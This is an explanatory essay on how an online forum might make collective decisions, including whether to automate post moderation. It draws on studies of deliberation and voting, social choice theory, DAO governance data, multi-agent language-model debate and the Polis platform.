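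The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries and found more support for AI that helps people decide than for AI that decides for them. The respondents were mostly young, urban and used to the internet, so they don't represent the world's population. When asked how they would like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4% wanted another person to. For rules about online content, 40.9% preferred AI assistance and 22.2% human assistance.

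Drafting lies somewhere between helping and deciding, and the answers CIP's respondents gave depended on what would happen to the draft. When asked about using AI to find common ground, 38.0% said communities should do so whenever it might be useful, but only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on the common ground it identified. Most (65.8%) said AI should never decide the rules that everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than people.

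## Do groups decide better by discussing or by voting?

A forum has to choose how long its members should discuss the options before voting, no matter who drafts them. Few experiments compare discussion alone with voting alone, because a discussion often ends without a decision. Most compare votes or averaged judgments made after discussion with those made without it. The findings depend on whether researchers measure accuracy, people's willingness to accept the decision, or the time a group needs to reach one.

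### Averaging after a short conversation

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with an audience of 5,180 in Buenos Aires. Working alone, people estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

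Averaging the answers of four groups, 20 people in total, gave 49% less error than averaging the first estimates of 1,400 people. A second chance to think explains little of this, because on the four questions that nobody discussed, the second round of estimates reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. The benefit came from combining several groups, since the answers of one or two groups were no more accurate than the average first estimate of five or ten people.

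Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but moved the groups further apart, which is the polarisation that Sunstein described. This improved accuracy here because the groups moved in different directions, so their errors partly cancelled out. The average of five revised estimates, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everybody's first estimates.

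The groups may also have reasoned together rather than just averaged their members' answers. Navajas and colleagues calculated what each group would have answered under each of seven simple rules, such as taking the median or trusting the most confident member. The groups' real answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the rules. In a second experiment, 100 students said that sharing arguments had contributed more to their answers than averaging or following confident people, although people may not know how they reached a number in one minute.

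The main analysis uses four trivia questions and the 280 groups, out of a possible 946, that had complete data. Participants also had no stake in the answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, describes follow-up experiments in chatrooms, which are closer to a forum. Groups that broke a problem into parts did better than groups that only combined their guesses, and researchers could quickly teach groups to break problems down. The forum's members could use this method to estimate how many harmless posts the tool hides in a year. If the forum gets 500 posts a day, the tool hides 4% of them and a tenth of those are harmless, the answer is about 730. A member who thinks that is too high can say which of the three figures is wrong.

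### Seeing answers without hearing reasons

An earlier experiment seemed to show the opposite. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 Zurich students in isolated cubicles, in sessions of 12. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders there had been in Switzerland in 2006, and estimated each answer five times. Between estimates, they saw the group's average on two questions, each person's estimate on two others, and nothing on the remaining two. They earned money for accuracy and had no reason to agree with one another.

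When the students could see other people's estimates, their own converged and they became more confident, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. Lorenz and colleagues explain the result with the identity that the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity of their estimates.

Suppose the tool hid 100 harmless posts last month, and Ana, Ben and Chloe guess 80, 100 and 150. Their average is 110, so its squared error is 100. Their individual squared errors average about 967, and the diversity of their guesses (the average squared distance from 110) is about 867. If all three see the average and adopt it, the typical member is much closer to the truth, but the group's answer is still 110 and Ben has given up the right answer. A moderator who reads three identical estimates would probably trust them more than the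 original ones, although the true number is no longer within their range.

The two experiments differ in two important ways, and comparing them can't show which matters more. The Zurich students saw numbers but could not ask where they came from, whereas people in Buenos Aires could give reasons. All 12 students in a Zurich session also responded to the same information, while the Buenos Aires groups talked separately and could make different mistakes.

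Other evidence suggests that groups do better when members can exchange reasons as well as answers. *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which groups of 11 to 25 students worked on logical and mathematical problems. Some could talk to their neighbours, while others could only look at their neighbours' answers. Answers improved faster among those who could talk. Most members had the right answer in only 3 of 12 groups before the discussion, and in all 12 afterwards.

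Mercier and Claidière then tested larger crowds, with 1,958 visitors to science fairs in 11 French towns. The visitors, in 33 groups averaging nearly 60 people, thought alone before talking to those sitting around them. One problem said that a baguette and a sweet cost €1.10 together and that the baguette costs €1 more than the sweet. The sweet costs 5 cents, although 10 cents is the tempting answer, and anyone who has seen why can show a neighbour. On problems like this, discussion improved both individual answers and the majority's answer. On factual questions, such as how many lifts the Empire State Building has, individual answers also improved, and the crowd's average answer improved or stayed about as good.

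A forum thread resembles both kinds of experiment. Replies can contain reasons, as in Buenos Aires, but upvotes show only how many people agree, much like the figures on the Zurich students' screens. The forum could show replies but hide upvotes until members have recorded their own answers.

### When talking makes a vote less accurate

*Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025) compared voting without discussion with voting after an open chat. Small groups judged whether statements were true or false. Half the statements were about politics or general knowledge, and half were claims by real politicians. Everyone first stated privately how likely each statement was to be true, and a majority vote decided the group's answer.

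Chatting made groups more accurate on hard statements, which individuals tended to get wrong, and less accurate on easy ones. As the jury theorem predicts, a vote alone does badly on the hard ones. If five independent voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 32% of the time. Discussion can change the answer a group is heading for, whether that answer is wrong or right.

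The result fits neither of the two simpler possibilities Burdea and Woon had considered. One was that discussion might help people reason and so improve every kind of decision. The other was that people might only pass on what they already believed, which could exaggerate the effect of majority voting, whether good or bad. The chat transcripts show people sharing facts, raising doubts and reasoning together, particularly on hard statements. People also gave more weight to what they learned from others when they had chatted with them than when they had only seen their votes.

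*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2012 paper that models how estimates change, likewise finds no general answer to whether influence helps, because the effect depends on how accurate and varied the initial estimates are.

Groups will find this finding hard to use, because people who are wrong seldom know it. The forum could take a private poll first and discuss only the questions on which members disagree or feel unsure. That would save time, but it would miss mistakes that nearly everyone makes with confidence, and those are the mistakes discussion could help most to correct.

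Researchers also disagree about how a group should end its discussion. According to Burdea and Woon, a 2015 study of general-knowledge questions found that groups judged worse under majority rule than under other rules. In a 2011 experiment, people had to work out which of two urns some balls came from, and majority rule was at least as efficient as unanimity, with or without communication. The tasks were so different that neither result shows which rule a forum should use.

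### Whether people accept the result

People can resent a decision rule even when it is accurate. In *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs*, Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam (2012) tested how people judge a procedure when the decision affects them. They offered 12 school classes in Gothenburg about €11 per pupil, which each class could give to charity or spend on itself. In half of the classes the pupils decided by secret ballot, and in the other half their teacher decided. Half of the classes in each group discussed the choice first, usually for about 20 minutes, and researchers made sure that everyone had a chance to speak. The 215 pupils then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

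| | Pupils vote | Teacher decides |
|---|---|---|
| With discussion | 5.93 | 4.80 |
| Without discussion | 6.02 | 3.64 |

Discussion made the teacher's decision seem fairer by more than a point, even though the teacher was free to ignore it. In classes that voted, discussion made no significant difference to how fair the decision seemed. A vote without discussion also seemed fairer than a discussion without a vote.

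Persson and colleagues found that discussion and voting both seemed fairer to pupils because they felt that they had influenced the result. Deliberative democrats might expect people to value discussion because it leads to better decisions, but the study found no sign of this. Moderators who want to keep control could therefore be tempted to gain some goodwill by listening to members and then do what they had planned anyway.

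Each combination covered only three classes, so one unusual class could have affected the result. The averages also combine pupils who got their way with pupils who didn't, so they can't show whether discussion makes losing easier to accept. After adjusting for other differences, Persson and colleagues found that pupils who got the outcome they wanted rated the procedure about 1.2 points fairer than those who didn't.

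Winning matters more when researchers ask about the decision itself. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues examined 28 experiments and concluded that getting the outcome one wants affects acceptance much more than the procedure does. In two survey experiments reported in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, people likewise found decisions much more acceptable when they got their way. A forum member may therefore agree that a vote was fair and still resent the rule it adopted. If so, discussion may help the losing side more by producing a compromise than by giving them a last chance to speak.

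### Discussions that never end

Wikipedia is a large online community that relies on discussion. Its editors can settle disputes in several ways, including simple majority votes, but one of the main official methods is a "request for comment", in which an editor writes a question or proposal and invites the whole community to discuss it. Someone who took no part, usually an experienced editor, can then close the discussion with a summary and a decision. Participants sometimes vote, but the aim is consensus, and Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions explains why some types of argument are stronger than others. A closer could therefore side with 12 editors who cite reliable sources against 20 who only state a preference.

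In 2018, Jane Im, Amy Zhang and two colleagues studied about 7,000 of these requests from 2011 to 2017 and interviewed ten of the editors who closed them most often. MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* reports that editors formally closed about 57% of the requests. Another 10% or so ended informally because participants overwhelmingly agreed. The remaining third went unresolved. A bot removes the notice inviting comments after 30 days, even if editors haven't reached a decision.

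Some requests failed because the opening question was unclear or deliberately biased. In others, participants bickered until the thread became too long and tangled for anyone to want to close it. Some topics were too obscure to attract other editors. Zhang also pointed to a shortage of people to close discussions, particularly long and important ones. A model the researchers trained could predict with 75% accuracy, within a week of the start, whether a request would be resolved.

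This doesn't prove that voting would have worked better. Editors make such requests about disputes they have already failed to settle on an article's discussion page, and nobody assigned similar disputes to a vote for comparison. A vote on a vague or biased question would have ended on time, but editors might still not have known what to do. Still, a discussion that nobody closes favours the status quo, as a consensus rule does, and a ballot with a closing date prevents this.

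### When language models debate

Developers have begun to use both discussion and voting with groups of AI agents. In a typical debate, several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then revise their own, sometimes for several rounds. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) found that 20.6% of such systems continue until the agents agree, while in 13.4% a judge weighs the arguments. Others take a vote or average the answers.

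In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether debate adds anything to voting. They gave seven sets of questions to five copies of a small model, and compared a majority vote on the first answers with a vote taken after each of several forms of debate.

| Average accuracy | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
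| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, voting's advantage came entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the best form of debate scored 76%. On the other six question sets, the two were about equal. For Llama, voting did better on most of the questions. Debate did somewhat better than voting on medical questions when the agents played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist.

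Choi and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, debate does not change an agent's expected accuracy. In their analogy, an urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same kind. The share of right balls rises to 4/6 with probability 3/5 and falls to 3/6 with probability 2/5, so on average it is still 3/5. Similarly, an agent that hears an answer becomes more inclined to repeat it, so a single debate can make the agent more or less accurate.

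The proof assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons for them. It therefore describes herding well, but it leaves out the weighing of reasons, which is the part of discussion that deliberative democrats value most. It doesn't apply to the French crowds, where one person could show another why the sweet costs 5 cents.

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three agents with different expert roles debate, and varied only how the debate ended. The agents either used one of four voting methods or had to reach one of three levels of agreement. With the small model Llama 3 8B, voting scored 13.2 percentage points higher than consensus on reasoning tasks but 2.8 points lower on tests of knowledge.

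The larger figure is misleading. Most of it comes from a set of murder mysteries, where voting beat consensus by 26.4 points because the small model often failed to follow the instructions when it had to reach consensus. The larger Llama 3 70B followed them, and the big gain disappeared. Consensus also seemed faster, at 1.42 rounds against 3.38 for voting, but agents couldn't vote until they had talked for three rounds.

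The agents' main weakness was agreeing too easily. Under approval voting, they often supported nearly all the answers, and 59% of the debates ended without a decision. More rounds of discussion tended to lower accuracy slightly. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points when every agent had to write its own answer before seeing the others', and by 7.4 points when agents could see one another's solutions from the previous round but not discuss them.

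These results don't apply directly to people. Copies of one model have much the same knowledge, so they learn little from discussion, whereas Chloe learned about the volunteers' workload from someone who knew about it. A model assigned the role of a doctor still lacks a doctor's experience. The agents also had no stake in the answers and no reason to resent being outvoted, and most of the tests had a known correct answer. Both studies used small models from 2024, which are far weaker than current ones.

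The results matter more if members send AI representatives to discuss proposals for them. If most of those representatives run on the same model, a long debate may produce agreement without giving members any new reason to trust it. The forum could at least require each representative to submit its member's view before reading the others'.

### Matching the procedure to the question

For the forum's questions about quantities, such as how many harmless posts the tool hides, members could write down their own estimates, discuss them in separate groups of about five, and average the groups' answers. Even 20 volunteers might produce a good estimate this way, if the Buenos Aires result holds for such questions. In a single large thread, everyone could follow the same early mistake.

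Other questions have an answer that one member can demonstrate to the rest. If a member finds the line in the tool's prompt that makes it hide posts about funerals, others can test the explanation by changing the line. Discussion suits these questions, and members who voted before anyone had explained the fault would mostly be guessing. For a true-or-false question that most members can already answer, a quick private vote takes less effort and may be more accurate.

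How much moderation to leave to a machine is mainly a question of values, so experiments on accuracy offer little guidance. Mercier and Claidière included questions such as how much compensation someone should get for losing a little finger at work, because discussion in small groups doesn't usually move people's answers to such questions in a consistent direction. Members can still use a discussion to learn what each option would involve and to find compromises. But the Gothenburg pupils rated a vote as equally fair with or without a discussion beforehand, so the forum shouldn't count on discussion alone to make the result more acceptable. A discussion with a deadline, followed by a secret ballot, would let members exchange reasons without letting the most persistent postpone the decision.

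For small decisions that are easy to reverse, such as the colour of the label on a flagged post, even a vote may take more time than it is worth. The moderators could ask for comments, choose a colour, and hold a vote only if enough members object.

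## Does discussion weaken whoever sets the agenda?

Discussion before a vote might also protect members from the moderators who arrange the vote. John Dryzek and Christian List made this case in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003). Against sceptics such as Riker, they argued that social choice theory itself shows why a democracy needs discussion, since discussion can create the conditions under which majority voting works. David Miller had already argued in *Deliberative democracy and social choice* (1992) that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked.

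### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

In *Two concepts of agreement*, List (2002) describes three steps by which discussion could produce single-peaked preferences. First, members come to see the issue in terms of one dimension, such as how much the forum should automate. Second, they agree on where each option lies along that dimension. Third, each member ranks the options by how close they are to that member's favourite point.

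List thinks the last two steps are fairly plausible, because placing the options is often a question of fact and ranking them by distance requires only consistency. Agreeing on a single dimension is harder, since members must first agree about what matters. List quotes the economist Dennis Mueller: "What is implausible is the assumption that the issue space is one dimensional".

If all three steps succeed, Black's theorem guarantees a Condorcet winner. If members also vote sincerely, moderators who use the amendment procedure can't change the result by reordering the votes, because the Condorcet winner beats every option it meets.

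The successive procedure gives less protection. The original preferences of Ana, Ben and Chloe were single-peaked, but a moderator could still defeat Flag by putting it to the vote first. Discussion can help by showing members how the others will vote. If they know that Off will beat Hide once Flag has failed, they can treat the first vote as a choice between Flag and Off. Ana and Ben both prefer Flag to Off, so Flag passes.

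### Offers that still work

Romer and Rosenthal's take-it-or-leave-it offer works even without a cycle. If the default is 20% and the median member's favourite is 50%, the moderators can get 80%, even if all 1,000 members agree that the percentage is the only thing in dispute. Discussion changes this limit only by moving the median member's favourite or the default, and each point the median moves shifts the limit by two. If arguments for the tool raise the median favourite from 50% to 55%, the moderators can get 90%. Moderators who have sole control over the proposal therefore have a strong reason to join the discussion.

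Under plurality voting, moderators can also split a majority whose preferences are single-peaked, and they can keep an issue off the ballot whatever members think about it. Agreement on one dimension does limit moderators who hold a series of votes, because the condition that Ali and colleagues identified normally fails when there is only one dimension. Moderators could escape this limit by combining the issue with a second one.

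### The test in deliberative polls

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested the theory with nine Deliberative Polls in the United States, Britain and Australia. Participants ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues, before and after discussion. For each issue, the researchers found the ordering of options along a line that fitted the most participants' rankings, and recorded the share of participants it fitted.

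Ana, Ben and Chloe score 100% with their original rankings. Once Chloe changes her mind, no line fits more than two of the three, and the score falls to 67%. With k options, each line fits 2^(k − 1) of the k! possible rankings, so the lowest possible score is 67% for three options, 33% for four and 13% for five, unless people rank some options equally.

| Issue | Options | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
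| Electricity policies, Texas (average of six polls) | 4 | 48% | 60% |
| Sharing property-tax revenue, New Haven | 4 | 52% | 80% |
| Goals for electricity supply, Texas (average of three polls) | 4 or 5 | 31% | 42% |
| Future of the airport, New Haven | 3 | 77% | 81% |
| Head of state, Australia | 3 | 83% | 78% |
| Future of the monarchy, Britain | 3 | 65% | 65% |

The average rise across the 13 issues was ten percentage points. It came from issues that had received little or moderate public attention. The three prominent issues (the airport, the Australian head of state and the British monarchy) changed very little on average. The rise was largest for tax sharing, perhaps because its options already formed a natural scale, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

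First choices became more concentrated on only four of the 13 issues, so participants didn't simply converge on the same favourite. On the ten issues for which the researchers could measure knowledge, the score rose by about 15 points among people who knew more after the discussion and five among those who knew less. This counts against the suspicion that participants merely copied rankings from politicians they liked. In New Haven, half of the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first. Most of each group's gain on taxes came while it was discussing them, which also suggests that the discussions caused the gains.

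However, every issue had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussion, so the polls don't show that discussion removed a cycle, only that it gave preferences more structure. Discussion did change what a majority wanted on eight issues, where a different option became the Condorcet winner.

The Australian poll came before the 1999 referendum on replacing the Queen with a president. After the discussion, the Condorcet winner had changed from a president elected directly by the people to one appointed by parliament. Among interviewees who had not taken part, and in a separate sample of 3,439 people questioned just after the referendum, a directly elected president still beat both alternatives. That option could not win the referendum because the ballot offered only an appointed president or the Queen, and Australians kept the Queen by about 55% to 45%.

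### When members are stubborn

Discussion can also create cycles. Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members respond to one another's rankings. In these simulations, discussion generally brought preferences closer to a version of single-peakedness that allows ties at the top, but it tended to create incoherent group preferences when members were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

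Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, repeated the simulations for rankings without ties. Members take turns to announce their rankings. After each announcement, every listener adopts the ranking that minimises

b × (distance from own ranking)² + (1 − b) × (distance from announced ranking)²

Here b is the listener's bias, which ranges from 0 to 1. One of the three distance measures in effect counts the pairs of options that appear in opposite orders in two rankings.

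Suppose b is 0.8, and Ana announces Hide, Flag, Off. This is the reverse of Chloe's original ranking, so they differ on all three pairs. If Chloe keeps her ranking, the formula gives 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. If she reverses one pair, it gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, so she moves. She can move to Flag, Off, Hide or to Off, Hide, Flag, which are equally good. Ben differs from Ana on only two pairs and keeps his ranking, because keeping it gives 0.8 and reversing one pair gives 1.0.

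If Chloe moves to Off, Hide, Flag, the result is the same cycle that the argument about volunteers' workload produced. Any two members now disagree on exactly two pairs of options, so nobody will move again. With a bias of 0.7 they would keep moving towards one another, and with a bias of 0.9 Chloe would not have moved at all. This fits Sahrani's finding that no cycles remained after discussion when biases were below about 0.73. Between 0.73 and 0.85, groups that had started without a cycle could end up with one.

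These new cycles appeared under only one of the three distance measures. The simulated members also hear rankings without reasons, so they can't learn what an issue is about. Sahrani built another model in which members also exchange views on where candidates stand on several policies, and found that this could reduce cycles. But the basic version of that model predicted individual opinions after a real American deliberation less accurately than the assumption that nobody had changed their mind.

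Whoever runs the discussion may also gain some influence over the result. In another set of simulations, Rad, Braun and Roy found that early speakers can influence the outcome more than later ones, even when everyone is fully rational (*Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*). A moderator who opens the thread could have this advantage.

The timing of when a moderator closes the thread may matter too. *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (2026) shows that a person can start and finish with single-peaked rankings but hold rankings that aren't single-peaked in between. A member who moves from Hide, Flag, Off to Off, Flag, Hide by swapping neighbouring options might go through Hide, Off, Flag and then Off, Hide, Flag. If the moderator called the vote at either of those intermediate steps, the member's ranking would not be single-peaked.

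### How common cycles are

If cycles are rare, discussion has little manipulation of this kind to prevent. Riker thought they mattered in practice and offered cases from American history. In one, from 1956, the House of Representatives considered federal money for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House passed the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker saw a cycle: majorities preferred the amended bill to the original, no bill to the amended one, and the original to no bill. But the House didn't vote that year on the original bill against no bill, so he inferred that part of the cycle.

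In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie re-examined this case and others, including Abraham Lincoln's election in 1860, and argued that Riker had misjudged what the people involved preferred. Such disputes are hard to settle because nobody at the time recorded how those people ranked all the options.

Where researchers do have rankings, the evidence mostly favours Mackie. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) cites several studies suggesting that cycles are rare even without organised discussion. Results from the 13 issues in the deliberative polls also support his view, as do the voting data in which Bredereck and colleagues found that the order of votes very rarely mattered.

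Even if every ranking were equally likely, three options would produce a cycle in only about 6% of three-member groups and about 9% of very large ones. Slight leanings in opinion usually reduce that risk, but they help more in a large electorate than in a small one. Suppose each voter has a 51% chance of preferring Flag to Hide, Flag to Off, and Off to Hide. Among 100,000 voters, all three majorities will almost certainly match those leanings, which prevents a cycle. Among the forum's 1,000 members, each majority has only about a 73% chance of matching, so the leanings would have to be stronger to give the same protection.

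The data also cover only the options people ranked, while McKelvey's theorem concerns all the policies somebody could propose. Even if there is no cycle among four proposals on a ballot, a moderator who can write a fifth may be able to create one.

### Discussion that adds a dimension

Discussion could also help the agenda setter. Riker thought that politicians who keep losing on one dimension try to introduce another that divides the winners. In his account of the decades before the Civil War, opponents of the dominant Democrats made slavery a leading national issue, which split the Democratic majority and led to Lincoln's election. Mackie disputes this account too. On the forum, a truthful remark about volunteers' workload was enough to add a second dimension and produce a cycle. A moderator who knew its likely effect could have made the same remark in order to cause the cycle.

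Riker accepted that voters with a common view of an issue would avoid cycles, but expected this only for "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without being prominent, and that their polls found gains on issues of this kind, such as electricity supply in Texas.

Other critics, Ottonelli and Porello (2012), argue in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* that agreement on a dimension may demand even more than agreement on the decision itself, and that it leaves little room for pluralism. As Sahrani explains their argument, members must all understand the dimension in the same way and place every option at the same point on it. Someone who accepts the reasons on both sides and wants a balance between them introduces another dimension.

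List answers a similar objection by pointing out that groups can avoid cycles with less structure. It is enough if any three options include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second or one that nobody ranks last. After Chloe changes her mind, the forum's options fail even this test, because each appears in all three positions.

The Australian poll gives the critics some support. Among participants who knew less at the end, the share who fitted the best line fell from 86% to 68%, close to the minimum of 67%. List and colleagues think a major reason was that the middle option on the best line changed from the directly elected president to the appointed president. Many of the less informed participants probably kept to the old line. Among those who knew more, the share rose from 79% to 88%. Discussion can therefore leave some members with a clearer shared view and divide others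 between two views of what the issue is about.

To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need an experiment that includes an agenda setter. They could pay one person in each group to bring about a particular result, and randomly assign groups to vote with or without discussion. The setter would choose the order of the votes in some groups and make a single offer in others. If Dryzek and List are right, discussion should reduce the setter's gain from choosing the order, but not necessarily the gain from making a single offer. If discussion mainly adds dimensions, setters should gain more from choosing the order in groups that talked, especially where somebody raised a new consideration. The researchers would have to let members suggest new options and ask them to rank every option, including any the setter left off the ballot, or they could miss cycles that a setter might exploit.

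## How much do proposal writers shape results online?

Records of real votes show how often the people who write proposals get their way, though they can't replace such an experiment. The largest collection comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that run financial services, fund projects or manage communities, and keep their rules and money on a blockchain. A DAO has no board or managers. Its members hold tokens, and most DAOs allot votes in proportion to them, so one person with 5,000 tokens outweighs 400 people with ten each.

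Most DAOs vote on Snapshot, a platform that checks how many tokens each voter holds but records votes outside the blockchain, which avoids transaction fees. A member who wants a decision writes a proposal with a title, an explanation and a list of options, and chooses the order of the options. The writer can vote like anyone else. By default, the page shows who wrote the proposal, how each member has voted so far and the running total.

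In ordinary companies, shareholders rarely reject management's proposals. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, asked whether proposal writers have a similar advantage where there is no management. They studied 127,281 Snapshot proposals and about 51 million votes from October 2020 to November 2023. They estimated how each option's share of the voting power cast varied with three features, controlling for lasting differences between DAOs and for factors such as the number of options.

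| Feature of the option | Extra share of voting power |
|---|---|
| The author voted for it | 58.8 percentage points |
| It approves the proposal (for example, "Yes") | 27.1 points |
| It is first on the list rather than second | 7.7 points |

These estimates cover the 93% of proposals in which each member picks a single option. The three features often coincide, because proposal writers tend to put "Yes" first and vote for it. The first option gets 70% of the voting power on average, but most of that lead disappears once the researchers allow for the other two features. The first option's advantage is 19.7 points when it is compared with all the others instead of only the second.

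### The author's own votes

Proposal authors have an advantage partly because they can vote their own tokens for the option they prefer. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes an extreme case in which someone acquired enough voting power in the Synthetify DAO to pass a proposal that transferred the DAO's treasury to themselves.

Many Snapshot proposals also attract very few voters. If the author is the only voter, the author's option gets 100%. Leaving out proposals with fewer than two votes removes about a quarter of the options in the main sample and reduces the author's advantage from 58.8 to 39.7 points.

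The researchers subtracted the proposal author's voting power and recalculated the vote shares to see how much support came from other people. Suppose members cast 1,000 tokens on a proposal with two options, including 300 that the author casts for one of them. If the others split 420 to 280 in favour of the author's option, it gets 720 of the 1,000 tokens, or 72%. Without the author's tokens, it gets 420 of 700, or 60%, and its lead falls from 44 points to 20.

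When Balietti and colleagues made this calculation for proposals on which both the author and other members voted, the author's advantage fell from 45.6 points to 29.7. About a third of the advantage therefore came from the author's own votes and two thirds from other voters. In a vote between two options, a 29.7-point advantage would mean a result of roughly 65% to 35%. The 29.7-point figure is more relevant to a forum where each member has one vote, because a proposer's own ballot hardly affects the total.

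Authors had a smaller advantage in the largest financial DAOs, 27 to 33 points with their own votes included. Members there have more money at stake and may read proposals more carefully. But the samples are much smaller, and the interval around the 33-point estimate runs from about 16 to 50.

### Influence or selection

Other members may vote with a proposal's author because they assume the author knows the subject, or because an early vote makes one option look like the winner. But authors could also end up on the winning side without influencing anyone. Suppose the members of a DAO discuss ten ideas, five with 80% support and five with 20%. Members who suggested the unpopular ideas drop them, while those who suggested the popular ones post them as proposals and vote for them. In the voting records, the author's option wins by 80% to 20% every time, although no author has changed anyone's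 vote.

DAO members often screen a proposal before a formal vote by discussing and revising it on a forum or testing it in an informal poll. This screening would also help explain why approving options have an especially large advantage (45 to 52 points) in the largest financial DAOs, where such discussion is common.

The timing of votes rules out one version of this explanation, that authors wait to see which option is winning and then join it. The author voted first in 54% of the 24,191 proposals with at least ten voters, and before half of the other voters in 84%. Authors could still have learned from the earlier discussion what members wanted. Balietti and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations and don't claim that authors caused the extra support.

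As Bachrach and Baratz warned, a run of victories can't show whether proposers sway voters or only anticipate what they will accept. The records also leave out proposals kept off the ballot.

### The order of the options

Better evidence about ballot order comes from elections in which chance decides who is listed first. California draws the letters of the alphabet in a lottery and uses that order to list candidates. If candidates listed first do better than similar candidates listed lower, the order must be the cause. Balietti and colleagues review research, including studies of this lottery, which finds that being listed first can help a candidate, mainly in contests that voters know little about.

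The order of options on Snapshot is seldom random, because proposal authors usually choose it and one of the platform's standard ballots always puts the approving option first. The 7.7 points may partly reflect other reasons for the first option's popularity that the model couldn't account for. In proposals where the author voted, the advantage of first place over second was only 4.3 points. Even if the order caused all 7.7 points, it could decide a close vote but not one like Codeberg's 358 to 144.

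An option's position seems to matter more when the author supports it. Excluding the author's own voting power, the author's option had an advantage of 42.4 points when it was listed first and 17.6 points when it was lower down. One explanation is that first place makes the author's preference more prominent. Another is that authors put "Yes" first on routine proposals that most members would support anyway, and vote for a lower option mainly when the question is more open. Snapshot could test these explanations by randomizing the order of options, as California does with candidates.

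### Votes that everyone can see

Later voters who can see a running total may follow it. Balietti and colleagues cite a 2013 randomised experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, which showed that earlier online ratings influence later ones. The Zurich students' estimates also converged when they could see one another's answers. A visible vote from a proposal's author could have a similar effect, particularly because the author often votes first.

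All but one of the DAOs examined in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* showed each vote as soon as a member cast it. Members who see their side winning may then not bother to vote, while others may copy influential members. The exception, Illuvium, uses "shielded voting", which encrypts the votes until the poll closes. Members of another DAO, Arbitrum, backed making this the default for their Snapshot votes in a non-binding poll, Arbitrum DAO's *Should the DAO Default to using Shielded Voting for Snapshot Votes?*

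*Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025), a paper on measuring decentralisation in DAOs, concludes that private voting should reduce herding, but Snapshot's version may not fully prevent it. Hiding the vote total doesn't stop a proposal writer from announcing a preference in the proposal or on the forum, but it would help researchers separate the effect of a visible vote from that of a persuasive argument.

### How Polis looks for agreement

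On Snapshot, one person writes the whole list of options. Polis participants write the statements themselves and vote on one another's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that they designed the platform to move agenda-setting power from the people who run a consultation to those who take part.

An organiser starts with a question and usually a few "seed" statements. Participants see one short statement at a time, such as "The tool should tell authors why it hid their post", and agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but can't reply to other people's. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It uses the table to place participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and then divides them into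 two to five groups.

To find statements with support in every group, Polis first estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree. If A people in a group have agreed with a statement and N have voted on it, including those who passed, the estimate is

P = (1 + A) / (2 + N)

The extra 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted and keep a single vote from looking like unanimity. Polis then multiplies all the groups' estimates together. Suppose the forum's participants fall into two groups, and 198 people in the larger group and 48 in the smaller one vote on each of two statements.

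| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool should keep hiding suspect posts on its own | 189 agree, so P = 190/200 = 0.95 | 9 agree, so P = 10/50 = 0.20 | 80% | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
| The tool should tell authors why it hid their post | 139 agree, so P = 140/200 = 0.70 | 34 agree, so P = 35/50 = 0.70 | 70% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

The first statement would win an ordinary vote because the larger group likes it, but the second gets a higher score because both groups like it. A small group can therefore keep a large one from presenting its preference as common ground.

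The score doesn't measure how much a statement matters to anyone, so a harmless remark can score higher than a serious compromise. Small and colleagues also say that Polis is poorly suited to yes-or-no questions and to ranking approaches. The forum could use Polis to discover that members want explanations for hidden posts, but it would still need a vote to choose between Hide, Flag and Off.

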